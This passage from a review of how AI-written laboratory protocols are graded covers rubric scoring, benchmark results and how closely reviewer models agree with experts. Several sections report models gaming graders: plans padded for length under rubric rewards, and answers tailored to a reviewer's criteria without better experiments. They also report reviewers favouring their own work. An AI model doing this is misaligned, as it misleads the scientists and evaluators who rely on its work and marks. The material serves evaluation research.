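Larger weights can't solve the whole problem, because most protocols can fail in several ways. Suppose a rubric has five essential criteria, each weighted as much as all the minor criteria combined. An answer that fails one essential criterion and meets everything else still scores 5/6, or 83%, even though the experiment can't work.

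*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of general research reports, similarly notes that a score of 60% can mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or only a lack of polish. It gives each criterion a weight from −5 to 5 and treats criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. Negative weights apply to things an answer should not contain. In the buffer example, "tells the reader to use the stock undiluted" could have a weight of −5, so an answer that did so would lose points as well as fail to earn them. This also discourages listing several dilutions in the hope that one is right. However, the formula still adds mandatory and optional criteria together, so an answer can make up for a mandatory failure with points earned elsewhere.

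*LifeSciBench* reports both an average score and a pass rate, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, had an average score of 57.6% but passed only 36.1% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports 109 tasks on which GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. It often found relevant evidence but missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete.

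An answer can meet a rubric's passing threshold and still contain a fatal error. Liu and colleagues' sample rubric for *LifeSciBench* has 76 points, with at most 10 for any one criterion, so an answer could fail any two criteria and still pass.

Errors count for much more in *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 65 tasks in molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small circular DNA molecule. In 50 of them, the model must write a protocol for making a specified plasmid from the materials available. A simulator then runs the protocol step by step. The protocol passes only if every operation is valid and the result is a single product with the right sequence.

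In the other 15 tasks, the model has to decide which plasmids an experiment needs. A program checks the sequences and the construction plan, and in ten of these tasks a language model also marks the written reasoning against a rubric. The final score is the program's score multiplied by the rubric score, and an answer needs 0.9 to pass. An excellent explanation therefore can't make up for a zero from the program, and an answer that scores 0.9 on both parts fails with a total of 0.81.

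OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate, 30.6%, and the other seven systems ranged from 8.6% to 22.2%. These figures can't be compared with those from *BenchBench-Protocol*, because the tasks, models and scoring all differ. Strict scoring can also hide how much of an answer is right. In one task that called for a set of five plasmids, 38 of the 39 sets that models submitted had four of them right, but none included the fifth, a control that the scientist would need to rule out another explanation of the result.

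A rubric with a point for each plasmid would give those sets 80%, but the benchmark failed all of them. Failing them makes sense for a scientist about to run the experiment, because the results would be ambiguous. The 80% is more informative to a developer who wants to know what to improve. An evaluator can report a weighted score for partial progress and separately state whether the protocol has any error that would ruin the experiment.

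### Two marks or three

Giving partial credit requires a middle mark. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a middle mark is worthwhile by having nine people and three language models grade the same research reports. With three marks (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), the models' agreement with the people was between 0.53 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

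Some of this rise is automatic, since markers have fewer ways to disagree when there are only two marks. But partial credit doesn't seem to have added much, because the three research systems tested ranked in the same order under both schemes.

*BenchBench-Protocol* uses three marks, but for a reason that does not conflict with this result. Sivakumar and colleagues expected model graders to be more stable with a coarse scale than with a wider numerical one, and they did not compare three marks with two. When Claude Opus 5 regraded their 20 tasks, it gave the same mark as GPT-5.6 Terra 81.2% of the time and a mark within one level 99.95% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements therefore involved the middle mark, as one would expect if "partial" is the hardest verdict to apply consistently.

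Splitting a criterion can let graders give partial credit while marking each part only yes or no. If a protocol gives the incubation temperature but not the time, a grader may want to give it a partial mark for "States the incubation conditions". With separate criteria for temperature and time, the grader marks one yes and the other no, which also records which value is missing. The sample rubric in *LifeSciBench* does this, with separate points for the share of tumour and non-tumour tissue in which a molecule occurs.

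However, splitting can change the weights by accident. If the author divides washing into six criteria and leaves incubation as one, washing counts for six times as much unless the author reduces the weight of each part.

### Rubrics written by language models

Expert rubrics take a long time to produce. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* took more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt. Evaluators who want rubrics for thousands of protocols will therefore want a language model to write them.

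Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, tested this on the related task of judging whether an AI agent has reproduced the experiments in a research paper. They had two models write rubrics in four settings, then checked how similar these were in meaning to expert rubrics and whether they led to similar scores for the same work.

In the best setting, the scores came close to a human baseline, which is encouraging for protocols because reproducing an experiment also involves many detailed steps. But the model-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, tended to give high scores, and adapted less well to the field of the paper. Generally high scores do little harm when an evaluator only wants to rank systems, but they matter much more when a fixed pass mark determines whether a protocol is ready to use.

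The better settings improved score agreement much more than rubric similarity. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that greater similarity to a human rubric does not necessarily lead to better judgments. So comparing the text of a model's rubric with an expert's has much the same weakness as comparing protocols by BLEU. A better test is whether the rubric separates good protocols from bad ones.

Models that write rubrics without examples tend to produce sensible but generic criteria. *RubricRAG* improved coverage by giving the model rubrics for related questions, but this also led to overlapping criteria, which count the same point twice.

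*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways such rubrics miss errors. A rubric may omit an essential criterion, or a criterion may be too vague to exclude a wrong answer. For the saline protocol, a rubric that never mentions concentration would have the first fault. The criterion "Uses a suitable amount of salt" would have the second, because a careless grader could accept 9 g in 100 ml.

These faults may be worse for protocols than for ordinary questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judgment accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics overemphasized features such as format and length, and neglected unstated requirements such as feasibility and safety. A laboratory protocol has many unstated requirements because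 its author expects a trained reader.

Having a model improve an expert's rubric is also risky. When Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite their criteria with extra qualifications and examples, agreement between model graders and people fell from about 0.74 to 0.53 on a two-mark scale. Short examples in the original expert criteria raised agreement, but only by one to three points. This suggests that an expert should check the wording of every criterion a model changes, even if the changes look like clarifications.

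### Whether a rubric is a hidden reference

Critics can object that a rubric turns the answer its author had in mind into a checklist, so a protocol that takes another valid route loses points, as it would with BLEU. The objection clearly applies to the accuracy score in *BioMARS 2.0*, where the checklist comes from one article.

The sample task in *LifeSciBench*, which involves data analysis rather than a bench protocol, shows how even a rubric written by careful experts can favour some accepted targets over others. It asks for the one or two most promising targeted treatments for a patient with cervical cancer, based on which molecules occur in the tumour. The rubric accepts five molecules as potential targets but gives most of its points for treatment to two of them, NECTIN4 and HER3. An answer that analyses the tissue correctly and recommends those two can earn at least 58 of the 76 points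 (76%) and pass. An answer with an equally good analysis that recommends two of the other accepted targets, F3 and TROP2, can earn 42 points for those parts (55%) and fail. Adding an unrequested caveat about another type of drug would raise its score only to 59%.

There may be good reasons for the preference. For example, F3 also occurs in most of the non-tumour tissue. But if F3 and TROP2 are poor choices, the rubric would be clearer if it marked them as wrong. As written, the score depends partly on how many of the author's preferred targets the answer mentions.

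Liu and colleagues took precautions against this in *LifeSciBench*. Reviewers checked that the question had asked for what each criterion required, and tasks needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. Such agreement shows that experts accept the rubric's answer, but they might also have accepted a different one if they had seen it.

*BenchBench-Protocol* has a similar risk because each rubric starts from what one scientist did. That scientist may have switched to a reagent because it was cheaper or already in the freezer. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's announcement of the benchmark, Singhal acknowledges that the team had to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning. Expert review should have removed many idiosyncratic criteria, but the results leave some doubt. Models did comparatively badly on tasks that depend on what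 an expert would consider the most likely or best approach. They may lack practical experience, as Benchling suggests, or some of their answers may have been reasonable alternatives that the rubric did not allow for.

Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure how well experts do on the tasks. The obvious way to do this is to give the questions to scientists who have not seen the rubrics. If experienced scientists scored 90%, the gap between them and Claude Opus 5 would be large and probably real. If they scored 65%, much of the missing credit would reflect differences of opinion or details that scientists don't bother to write down. Even 20 tasks and a few scientists would help distinguish these cases.

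The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning* mostly avoids the problem of multiple right answers. It can work out the product of each step, so it accepts any valid route to the target plasmid, even one that nobody considered when the benchmark was built. Few other protocols have outcomes that a program can predict so exactly.

How well the remaining criteria work depends largely on whether they describe a purpose or a method. In the earlier example of removing bacteria from a liquid, "Centrifuges the liquid and keeps the supernatant" is easy to mark but penalises filtering. "Removes the bacteria" allows both methods, but a grader who knows little about filters may accept one with pores that are too large. "Removes the bacteria, for example by centrifuging or with a 0.2 µm filter" is better because it states the purpose and gives the grader examples of adequate methods. The grader still has to recognise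 sound methods that aren't among the examples.

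## How far reviewer models agree with experts

A reviewer model is a language model that grades or criticises protocols. It can choose the better of two protocols, give a protocol an overall mark, or mark it on each item of a rubric. The better of two protocols may still fail, since both might incubate *E. coli* at 4 °C, and an overall mark of 4 out of 5 doesn't show what was wrong. Rubric marks are the easiest to check, because an expert can mark the same items and compare the results.

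Few studies of protocols have measured how often reviewer models agree with experts, so some of the best evidence comes from the related tasks of planning simulated chemistry experiments and analysing microscope images.

### Early reviewer models

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a reviewer in 2023. They gave it a description of a protocol and the list of allowed functions, then asked which of two pieces of pseudocode better matched the description. One was the reference, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had written the other. GPT-4 chose the reference in 56% to 64% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

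O'Donoghue and colleagues point out two possible explanations for this result. The model-written versions may have been mostly correct, or GPT-4 may have been unable to recognise the incorrect ones. Another of their results supports the second explanation, at least for the order of steps. Shuffling the list of functions raised the normalised edit distance of GPT-3.5's pseudocode from 0.50 to 0.95, yet GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's version slightly more often (41% of the time, up from 36%). Some of the extra distance may reflect harmless changes of order, but shuffling the list is unlikely to have improved the protocols.

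Yi, Lim and Yoon (2024), in *ProtoMed-LLM*, used marks instead of choices. They had several models convert published protocols into pseudocode, using a fixed list of laboratory actions. Llama-3, an open model from Meta, then compared each result with GPT-4's pseudocode for the same protocol and marked it from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Four of these (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance) came from a method for grading summaries, and Yi and colleagues added precision and coverage. The score for each criterion is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability *p* that the reviewer assigns to each mark *s*:

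$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)$$

If a reviewer model gives a 70% probability to a mark of 4 and 30% to a mark of 5, its score is 4.3.

Yi and colleagues chose Llama-3 because it did best on a test in which each candidate reviewer compared a piece of pseudocode with itself, so the right mark was always 5. Llama-3 averaged 5.00 on all six criteria, while three GPT models averaged between 4.77 and 4.99. But the test included no faulty pseudocode, so a reviewer that gave everything a 5 would also have scored perfectly, and the results couldn't show whether Llama-3 would detect errors.

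The choice of baseline also affected which model came first. GPT-4 scored 5.00 when its own pseudocode was the baseline. When Llama-3 used the original protocols as the baseline, GPT-4 averaged 4.49, about the same as Cohere+ (4.50) and GPT-4o (4.46). Yi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's pseudocode may be incorrect and that criteria designed for summaries may not suit protocols.

### Agreement about which system is better

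Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, compared automatic scores with expert judgements of complete protocols. They built ProtoPilot, a system that writes protocols and converts them into code for laboratory robots. They scored its protocols on 294 tasks using an automated seven-part rubric, which included the soundness of parameters and how well the protocol answers the request. Three laboratory scientists then ranked protocols from seven systems for 34 requests, without knowing which system had written each one.

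The rubric scores and the scientists' rankings of the seven systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. This measure compares two rank orders and runs from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With seven systems and no ties, a correlation of 0.93 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the two rankings must be the same except for two swaps between neighbours. One disagreement was over second place, which went to BioProAgent under the rubric and to LabScript-AI in the scientists' ranking.

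That is close agreement, but seven systems are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.99. The scientists also often disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.495, which they describe as moderate agreement. Kendall's W is 1 when all raters give the same ranking, but three people ranking at random would still average about 0.33. For *m* raters, the average Spearman correlation between two of them is

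$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{3 \times 0.495 - 1}{2} \approx 0.24$$

So two of these scientists, ranking the same seven protocols, typically agreed only weakly.

One scientist ranked ProtoPilot's protocol first for 82% of requests, another for 38% and a third for 91%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in strictness, but that can't explain it, because even a strict rater has to rank one protocol first. The scientists more likely valued different things, such as brevity or detail.

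All three still put ProtoPilot first more often than any other system, so its lead is well supported. Averaging over 34 requests cancels out much of the disagreement about single protocols, which is how the rubric could match the scientists' overall ranking so closely. The correlation is much weaker evidence that a protocol scoring 95 is better than one scoring 90.

The rubric scores and the scientists' rankings also differed on the hardest tasks. ProtoPilot's rubric score fell only from 96.5 on the easiest tasks to 94.0 on the hardest, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that its advantage grew with difficulty. But the scientists ranked it first for 80% of the easiest requests, 78% of the intermediate ones and 60% of the hardest. With only 5 easy requests and 14 hard ones, the drop may be due to chance, but the rankings don't confirm that the advantage grew.

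Li and colleagues instead compared their reviewer models' average marks with those of experts. Two models had graded the repaired protocols, structured representations and robot code in *LabCompiler*. Eight biologists, each with three to five years of relevant experience, then marked 30% of the responses again. Two biologists marked each response without knowing which system had produced it or what marks the models had given. Across the tasks, the experts' averages differed from the models' by less than two points out of 100.

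The small difference between the average marks shows that the reviewer models were not much harsher or more lenient than the experts overall, but not that they agreed about any particular response. Suppose the experts give four repaired protocols marks of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and a model gives them 0, 0, 2 and 2. Both averages are 1, but the model is wrong about every protocol. Real reviewer models are unlikely to be that bad, but they could still make many errors that cancel out in the average.

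### Agreement about single answers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) measured agreement on both whole systems and single answers. In its benchmark, a language model must identify which of 20 mechanisms explains a simulated chemical reaction. The model can choose up to five experiments and sees how well each mechanism fits the results.

Two reviewer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, marked the reasoning behind each experiment from 0 to 2 on several criteria. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently marked 60 answers, six from each of ten models, on two of these criteria: whether the proposed experiment would distinguish between the remaining mechanisms, and whether the answer made specific predictions about what each mechanism would produce. The table shows Spearman correlations.

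| Criterion and level | Between the experts | Expert 1 and reviewer models | Expert 2 and reviewer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment design, single answers | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Experiment design, model averages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Predictions, single answers | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Predictions, model averages | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

For predictions, the reviewer models agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. For the design of single experiments, they agreed less well, although the confidence intervals overlap. One possible reason is that a reader can recognise a specific prediction from the text, but has to understand the chemistry to judge whether an experiment would distinguish between two mechanisms. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a protocol states an incubation temperature than whether that temperature is right.

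The reviewer models agreed with the experts more closely on averages of six answers than on single answers, because averaging cancels out some of the random error. But with only ten averages to compare, the correlations are uncertain. For experiment design, the first expert's correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.88.

Kuroki and colleagues concluded that the marks for predictions met their validation criteria, while the evidence for experiment design was less consistent. A model that reviews protocols may likewise be reliable on one part of a rubric but not another, so one agreement figure for the whole rubric isn't enough.

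### Cohen's kappa and missed faults

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) checks in detail how a reviewer model marks rubric items in biology. In this benchmark, AI agents analyse microscope images from published studies. One score compares their results with the correct answers. For a separate process score, Claude Sonnet 5 reads each agent's code, figures and reports and marks them against a rubric written by experts.

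A cell biologist marked 20 of these analyses without seeing the model's decisions. The biologist and the model both gave a definite verdict on 922 items, and they agreed on 87% of them. The table gives approximate counts, reconstructed from the published percentages.

| | Expert passed | Expert failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passed | 622 | 68 | 690 |
| Model failed | 50 | 182 | 232 |
| Total | 672 | 250 | 922 |

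Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both markers passed most items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from two markers who pass items at these rates but otherwise at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The expert passed 73% of the items and the model passed 75%. By chance, both would pass an item 0.73 × 0.75 = 55% of the time and both would fail it 0.27 × 0.25 = 7% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 61%. The observed agreement was 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.67, which matches the published value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

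The model passed 27% of the items that the expert had failed, but failed only 7% of those that the expert had passed. Because the expert passed many more items than they failed, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and the overall pass rates differed by only two percentage points. If Pan and colleagues had compared only the averages, the model would have seemed to agree almost perfectly with the expert.

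The difference can be even larger when faults are rare. Suppose an expert finds a fatal error in 10 of 100 protocols, and two reviewer models assess the same 100.

| Reviewer model | Agreement with expert | Kappa | Fatal errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every protocol | 90% | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Finds six fatal errors, with no false alarms | 96% | 0.73 | 6 of 10 |

Kappa shows that the first model is useless, but the second model's kappa looks quite good even though that model approves four protocols that would ruin an experiment. An evaluator should therefore report the share of serious faults that a reviewer model misses and the share of sound protocols that it rejects, rather than relying on agreement or kappa alone.

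Agreement in *BIABench* also depended on the type of item. Kappa was 0.87 for whether the agent had understood its input and 0.47 for its choice of tools. Agreement was lower where the reviewer had to judge whether a choice was suitable, as it was for experiment design in *Beyond Accuracy*.

Adding up the items didn't remove the disagreement between the expert and the model, whose total process scores for the 20 analyses had a correlation of only 0.54. Averaging helps most when the analyses differ a lot in quality, and here the model scored almost none of them below half. When scores are that close together, a few wrong verdicts can change the ranking.

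### Longer and better-presented answers

O'Donoghue and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a GPT reviewer tended to prefer longer and more coherent text, even when it was not more correct. They also cite evidence that the order in which a reviewer sees two answers can affect its choice. Evaluators can easily test for this by asking twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and can count the result as a tie if the choice changes.

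Length is harder to deal with. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, using a reviewer model's rubric marks as the reward. In early experiments, the plans became much longer. Goel and colleagues say this happened because a longer plan is more likely to cover any given rubric item, and because reviewer models tend to favour long answers anyway. The first reason isn't necessarily a fault in the reviewer, since adding a missing incubation time makes a protocol both longer and better.

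They responded by penalising any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit, while letting the model reason at any length beforehand. A similar limit could discourage padding in protocols, but it would have to vary with the experiment. A single limit for both a saline solution and a 90-step procedure would either allow padding in the first or force the author to omit necessary details from the second.

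Goel and colleagues also had the reviewer mark each item by listing which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated. The guidelines covered faults such as vague proposals and overlooked flaws, and an item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. In their early experiments, this gave better-grounded marks than asking directly for a verdict or a number. For protocols, naming the faulty step and the reason would also give a scientist something specific to check.

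A model can still tailor its answers to what the reviewer rewards. Kuroki and colleagues gave nine models new instructions listing the reasoning steps on which the reviewers would mark them. The average marks for predictions rose for all nine. But the models' success at identifying the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The answers contained more explicit predictions, but there was no clear sign that the experiments had become more informative. Similarly, a protocol could gain marks for a false explanation of why 4 °C is a suitable temperature for growing *E. coli*, if the reviewer rewards explanations without checking them.

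### Self-grading and shared blind spots

A reviewer model may also favour its own work. Yi and colleagues argue that Llama-3 didn't, because it gave GPT-4's pseudocode higher marks than its own. This is weak evidence, since Llama-3 could have marked its own work too generously and still placed it below GPT-4's, particularly as GPT-4's output was also the baseline. To detect favouritism, an evaluator needs to compare a model's marks for its own work with another reviewer's marks for the same work.

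Kuroki and colleagues made that comparison with their two reviewer models. Each model gave its own answers higher marks than the other model gave them, by 0.038 for GPT-5.4 and 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.7 on the scale from 0 to 2. Favouritism would produce differences in this direction, but these are tiny. Kuroki and colleagues still excluded every mark a model gave its own answers, an easy precaution with at least two reviewers. The regrading in *BenchBench-Protocol*, in which Claude Opus 5 raised its own score the most, is a stronger sign of possible favouritism.

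Li and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Pro as one of their two reviewers and as one of the systems under test. The results don't suggest that Gemini benefited from grading its own repairs. It averaged slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on identifying the type of error in a protocol, which needed no reviewer (52.8% against 50.8%), but slightly lower on the quality of repairs, which it helped to grade (34.1 against 35.9). This is only a rough check, because a model can be better at finding errors than at repairing them.

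Self-grading can still be useful for training. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training as the reviewer. Unlike the writer, it could see a rubric drawn from a published paper. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. The reviewer's marks must therefore have generally favoured better plans, which Goel and colleagues say is all that training requires. A scientist deciding whether to run a particular protocol needs much more reliable marks.

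Using a different model as the reviewer avoids self-grading, but the models can still share blind spots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the two reviewers ranked the ten models almost identically on experiment design, with a correlation of 0.98 on a larger set of 400 answers. Their agreement on single answers was only 0.55. Even the near-identical rankings don't show that the reviewers were right, since both could have made the same mistakes.

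The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two models each miss 27% of faults and wrongly reject 7% of sound items, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in *BIABench*, and an item passes only if both models pass it. If their errors are independent, the pair misses about 7% of faults (0.27 × 0.27) and wrongly rejects about 14% of sound items. If they always make the same errors, the pair still misses 27%, and the second reviewer adds expense without catching more faults. Pan and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers, and both had almost the same kappa as Claude Sonnet 5. Similar kappas don't show whether the models missed the same faults, so an evaluator has to compare their errors item by item to find out.

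Reviewer models can also be used to decide which answers an expert needs to read. Kuroki and colleagues looked at 48 answers that neither model had written. Both models gave 21 of them full marks for experiment design, and each expert agreed with 20 of those 21 marks. This suggests that experts could spend less time on answers that both models rate highly. But neither the models nor the experts knew how informative the experiments would turn out to be, and no answer received a zero for design from both models. The result therefore can't show how well the models recognise a very bad experiment.

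### When experts are an imperfect standard

Expert scores can be a poor guide to whether the work succeeded. In *BIABench*, the expert's process scores had practically no correlation (−0.03) with whether the 20 analyses reached the right result. A reviewer model that matched the expert perfectly would therefore have been no better than the expert at identifying the correct analyses.

This partly reflects the purpose of the process score, which covers quality control, figures and documentation but not the final answer. A protocol rubric that focused on amounts, temperatures and the order of steps should do better. But a rubric that gives many marks for clear headings and explanations could have the same problem, even if experts and models agree on every item.

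Expert disagreement also limits what a validation study can show. Pan and colleagues relied on one biologist, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion. With at least two experts, an evaluator can compare how closely the model agrees with each expert to how closely the experts agree with each other, as Kuroki and colleagues did. If the experts disagree about whether a step is necessary, they should discuss it or run the protocol with and without the step before anyone counts the model as wrong.

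A validation study also needs enough faulty protocols. If a sample contains ten fatal errors and the model misses three, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Adding sound protocols would make the estimate of overall agreement more precise but would not narrow that interval. Researchers can collect more protocols that experts have found to be faulty or plant known errors in sound ones.

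## Tests of whether models find errors in protocols

When a reviewer model reports a fault in a newly written protocol and an expert disagrees, either could be right. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a protocol that scientists already accept, making one change that would ruin the experiment, and asking a model to find it. For example, if they change the incubation temperature for *E. coli* from 37 °C to 4 °C, a model that objects only to the volume of broth has missed the planted error.

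This standard assumes that the original protocol is sound and the change is harmful, but neither is certain. Errington and colleagues had to change two-thirds of their peer-reviewed protocols once laboratory work began, so a source protocol may well contain an error that nobody planted. A model that reports that error instead of the planted one gets no credit.

### Naming an error and repairing it

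Li and colleagues built a test of this kind for *LabCompiler* in October 2026. They generated about 4,000 altered versions of protocols from SciRecipe, the collection behind Thoth. After automated checks, they kept 600 for each of four error types, with one error per protocol. They used 100 of each type to build a memory of troubleshooting advice for LabCompiler and the other 2,000 as the test. Five biologists with doctorates reviewed a fifth of the test protocols.

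A model has to choose which of the four error types a protocol contains and write a corrected version. A random guess at the type would be right 25% of the time. Two reviewer models mark each repair as 0 (not fixed, or a new error introduced), 1 (partly fixed) or 2 (fixed), and Li and colleagues convert the average to a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with LabCompiler, which runs on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. LabCompiler uses its memory in this comparison.

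| Planted error | Example | Opus 5: right type | Opus 5: repair | LabCompiler: right type | LabCompiler: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical step deleted | No step to stop a labelling reaction before washing | 78.4% | 38.9 | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Parameter or reagent replaced | 4 °C for 37 °C | 79.4% | 61.2 | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Steps inconsistent | Number of samples changes between steps | 54.4% | 56.2 | 66.8% | 72.4 |
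| Instruction ambiguous | "An appropriate amount" for 500 µl | 47.4% | 25.3 | 64.2% | 35.3 |

The gap between naming and repair is widest for deleted steps. Claude Opus 5's repair score of 38.9 means that it fully repaired at most 39% of those protocols, although it named the error type in 78%. Naming the type doesn't require knowing which step is missing. A model that answers "deleted step" whenever it finds nothing else wrong would also do well on deleted steps and badly on other errors. MiniMax-M3, for example, correctly named 68% of the deleted steps but only 27% of the ambiguous instructions, which is close to chance.

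Some repairs also can't be worked out from the text. If the original said 500 µl and the altered version says "an appropriate amount", several volumes may be reasonable. LabCompiler is designed to leave such questions for a person, as a careful technician would want. But the marking scheme gives 0 for an unresolved defect, so a model could lose all the marks for asking how much buffer to add. The low repair scores for ambiguity are therefore weak evidence that models overlook vague instructions.

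For inconsistent steps, Claude Opus 5's repair score is higher than its type accuracy, so it must have earned some repair marks on protocols whose error type it got wrong. A wrong number of samples, for example, can look like a replaced parameter. Type accuracy can therefore understate how often a model finds an error as well as overstate it. Li and colleagues recorded the location of each error and could have scored models on pointing to the right step, which would have been more informative.

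Their other test uses 259 protocols that student teams wrote for iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology. Experts found real mistakes in these protocols and wrote the corrections. LabCompiler did about as well on these mistakes as on the planted errors, naming 76.8% of the error types (against 77.6% for planted errors) with a repair score of 55.5 (against 54.0). DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own named fewer types than it did for planted errors (43.6% against 50.8%) but made slightly better repairs (39.5 against 35.9).

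These results are encouraging for the use of planted errors, particularly because LabCompiler built its memory without any iGEM protocols. But the experts kept only protocols with a clear main defect and a defensible correction, so both tests probably underrepresent errors that experts would argue about or that involve several steps.

### False alarms

Every protocol in the *LabCompiler* tests contains an error, so the scores can't measure how often a model reports errors in sound protocols. A model that reported an error in every protocol would lose no points. In practice, a model that constantly raises false alarms wastes scientists' time, and they will soon ignore its warnings.

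In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms using 1,304 faulty protocols and 1,345 sound ones, each with at most seven steps. They asked general-purpose models whether each protocol contained a substantive error and, separately, whether each step did. They also trained a small model, BioPRM, on over 22,000 similar examples.

| Model | Faulty protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged | Errors detected (estimate) | Faulty steps flagged |
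|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% | 45% | 51% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% | 77% | 70% |

The estimate in the fourth column corrects for lucky alarms. Suppose a model really detects a share *d* of the errors and otherwise flags a faulty protocol as often as it flags a sound one. If *h* is the share of faulty protocols it flags and *f* is the share of sound ones,

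$$h = d + (1-d)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

For GPT-6-luna, this gives (0.75 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or about 57%. When asked about each step separately, it also flagged 57% of the faulty steps, which suggests that the correction is roughly right. Much of GPT-6-luna's large lead over Qwen3.8-flash-next on faulty protocols alone comes from reporting errors more often overall.

Combined scores can hide this too. The F1 score gives equal weight to precision (here, the share of flagged protocols that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty protocols that are flagged). Med-PRM, a checker for medical reasoning that Shao and colleagues adapted to protocols, flagged over 99% of both faulty and sound protocols, so it was useless as a filter. Yet its F1 score was 66%, about the same as GPT-6-luna's 65%.

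False alarms matter more when serious errors are rare. If a share *π* of protocols are faulty, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 10 of 100 protocols were faulty, GPT-6-luna would flag about 8 of them along with 38 or 39 sound ones, so only 16% of the protocols it flagged would be faulty. For BioPRM, about 49% of the flagged protocols would be faulty.

Longer protocols give a model more chances to raise a false alarm. GPT-6-luna flagged 8.4% of sound steps, and BioPRM flagged 1.6%. If a model's mistakes on different steps were independent, GPT-6-luna would flag at least one step in about 65% of sound 12-step protocols. BioPRM would do so in about 18% of sound 12-step protocols and about 77% of those with 90 steps.

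These rates may not be typical. Shao and colleagues treated the SciRecipe originals as correct without reviewing them again, so some apparent false alarms may have been real errors. They also told the general models to answer with a single digit and no explanation, and neither GPT-6-luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 was its developer's strongest model. BioPRM had an advantage because it was trained on errors produced by the same process as the test errors, and Shao and colleagues have not yet tested it on natural errors.

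*BioProBench*, by Liu and colleagues, also tests whether models can tell faulty steps from sound ones. GPT-5's accuracy of 68%, mentioned earlier, counts missed errors and false alarms together. If half of the steps were faulty, a model could reach 68% by finding 86% of the errors and wrongly flagging half of the sound steps, or by finding 46% of the errors and wrongly flagging a tenth of the sound steps. A scientist might tolerate the first model's false alarms for an expensive experiment that is hard to repeat, but probably not in daily use.

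### Why ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench scores differ

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, two tests of finding errors in protocols. Experts scored 79% and 38%. The model did about as well as experts on both tests, but how reliably it seems to find errors depends heavily on which test is used.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, released ProtocolQA in July 2024 as part of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. The questions are multiple-choice. A typical one presents a protocol with an error, describes a disappointing result, and asks which option would explain the result or fix it.

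Igor Ivanov introduced BioLP-bench the same year. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a Meta coding model, describes the task as identifying a mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including copying and sequencing DNA. The model has to answer in its own words rather than choose from a list, and another model grades the answer.

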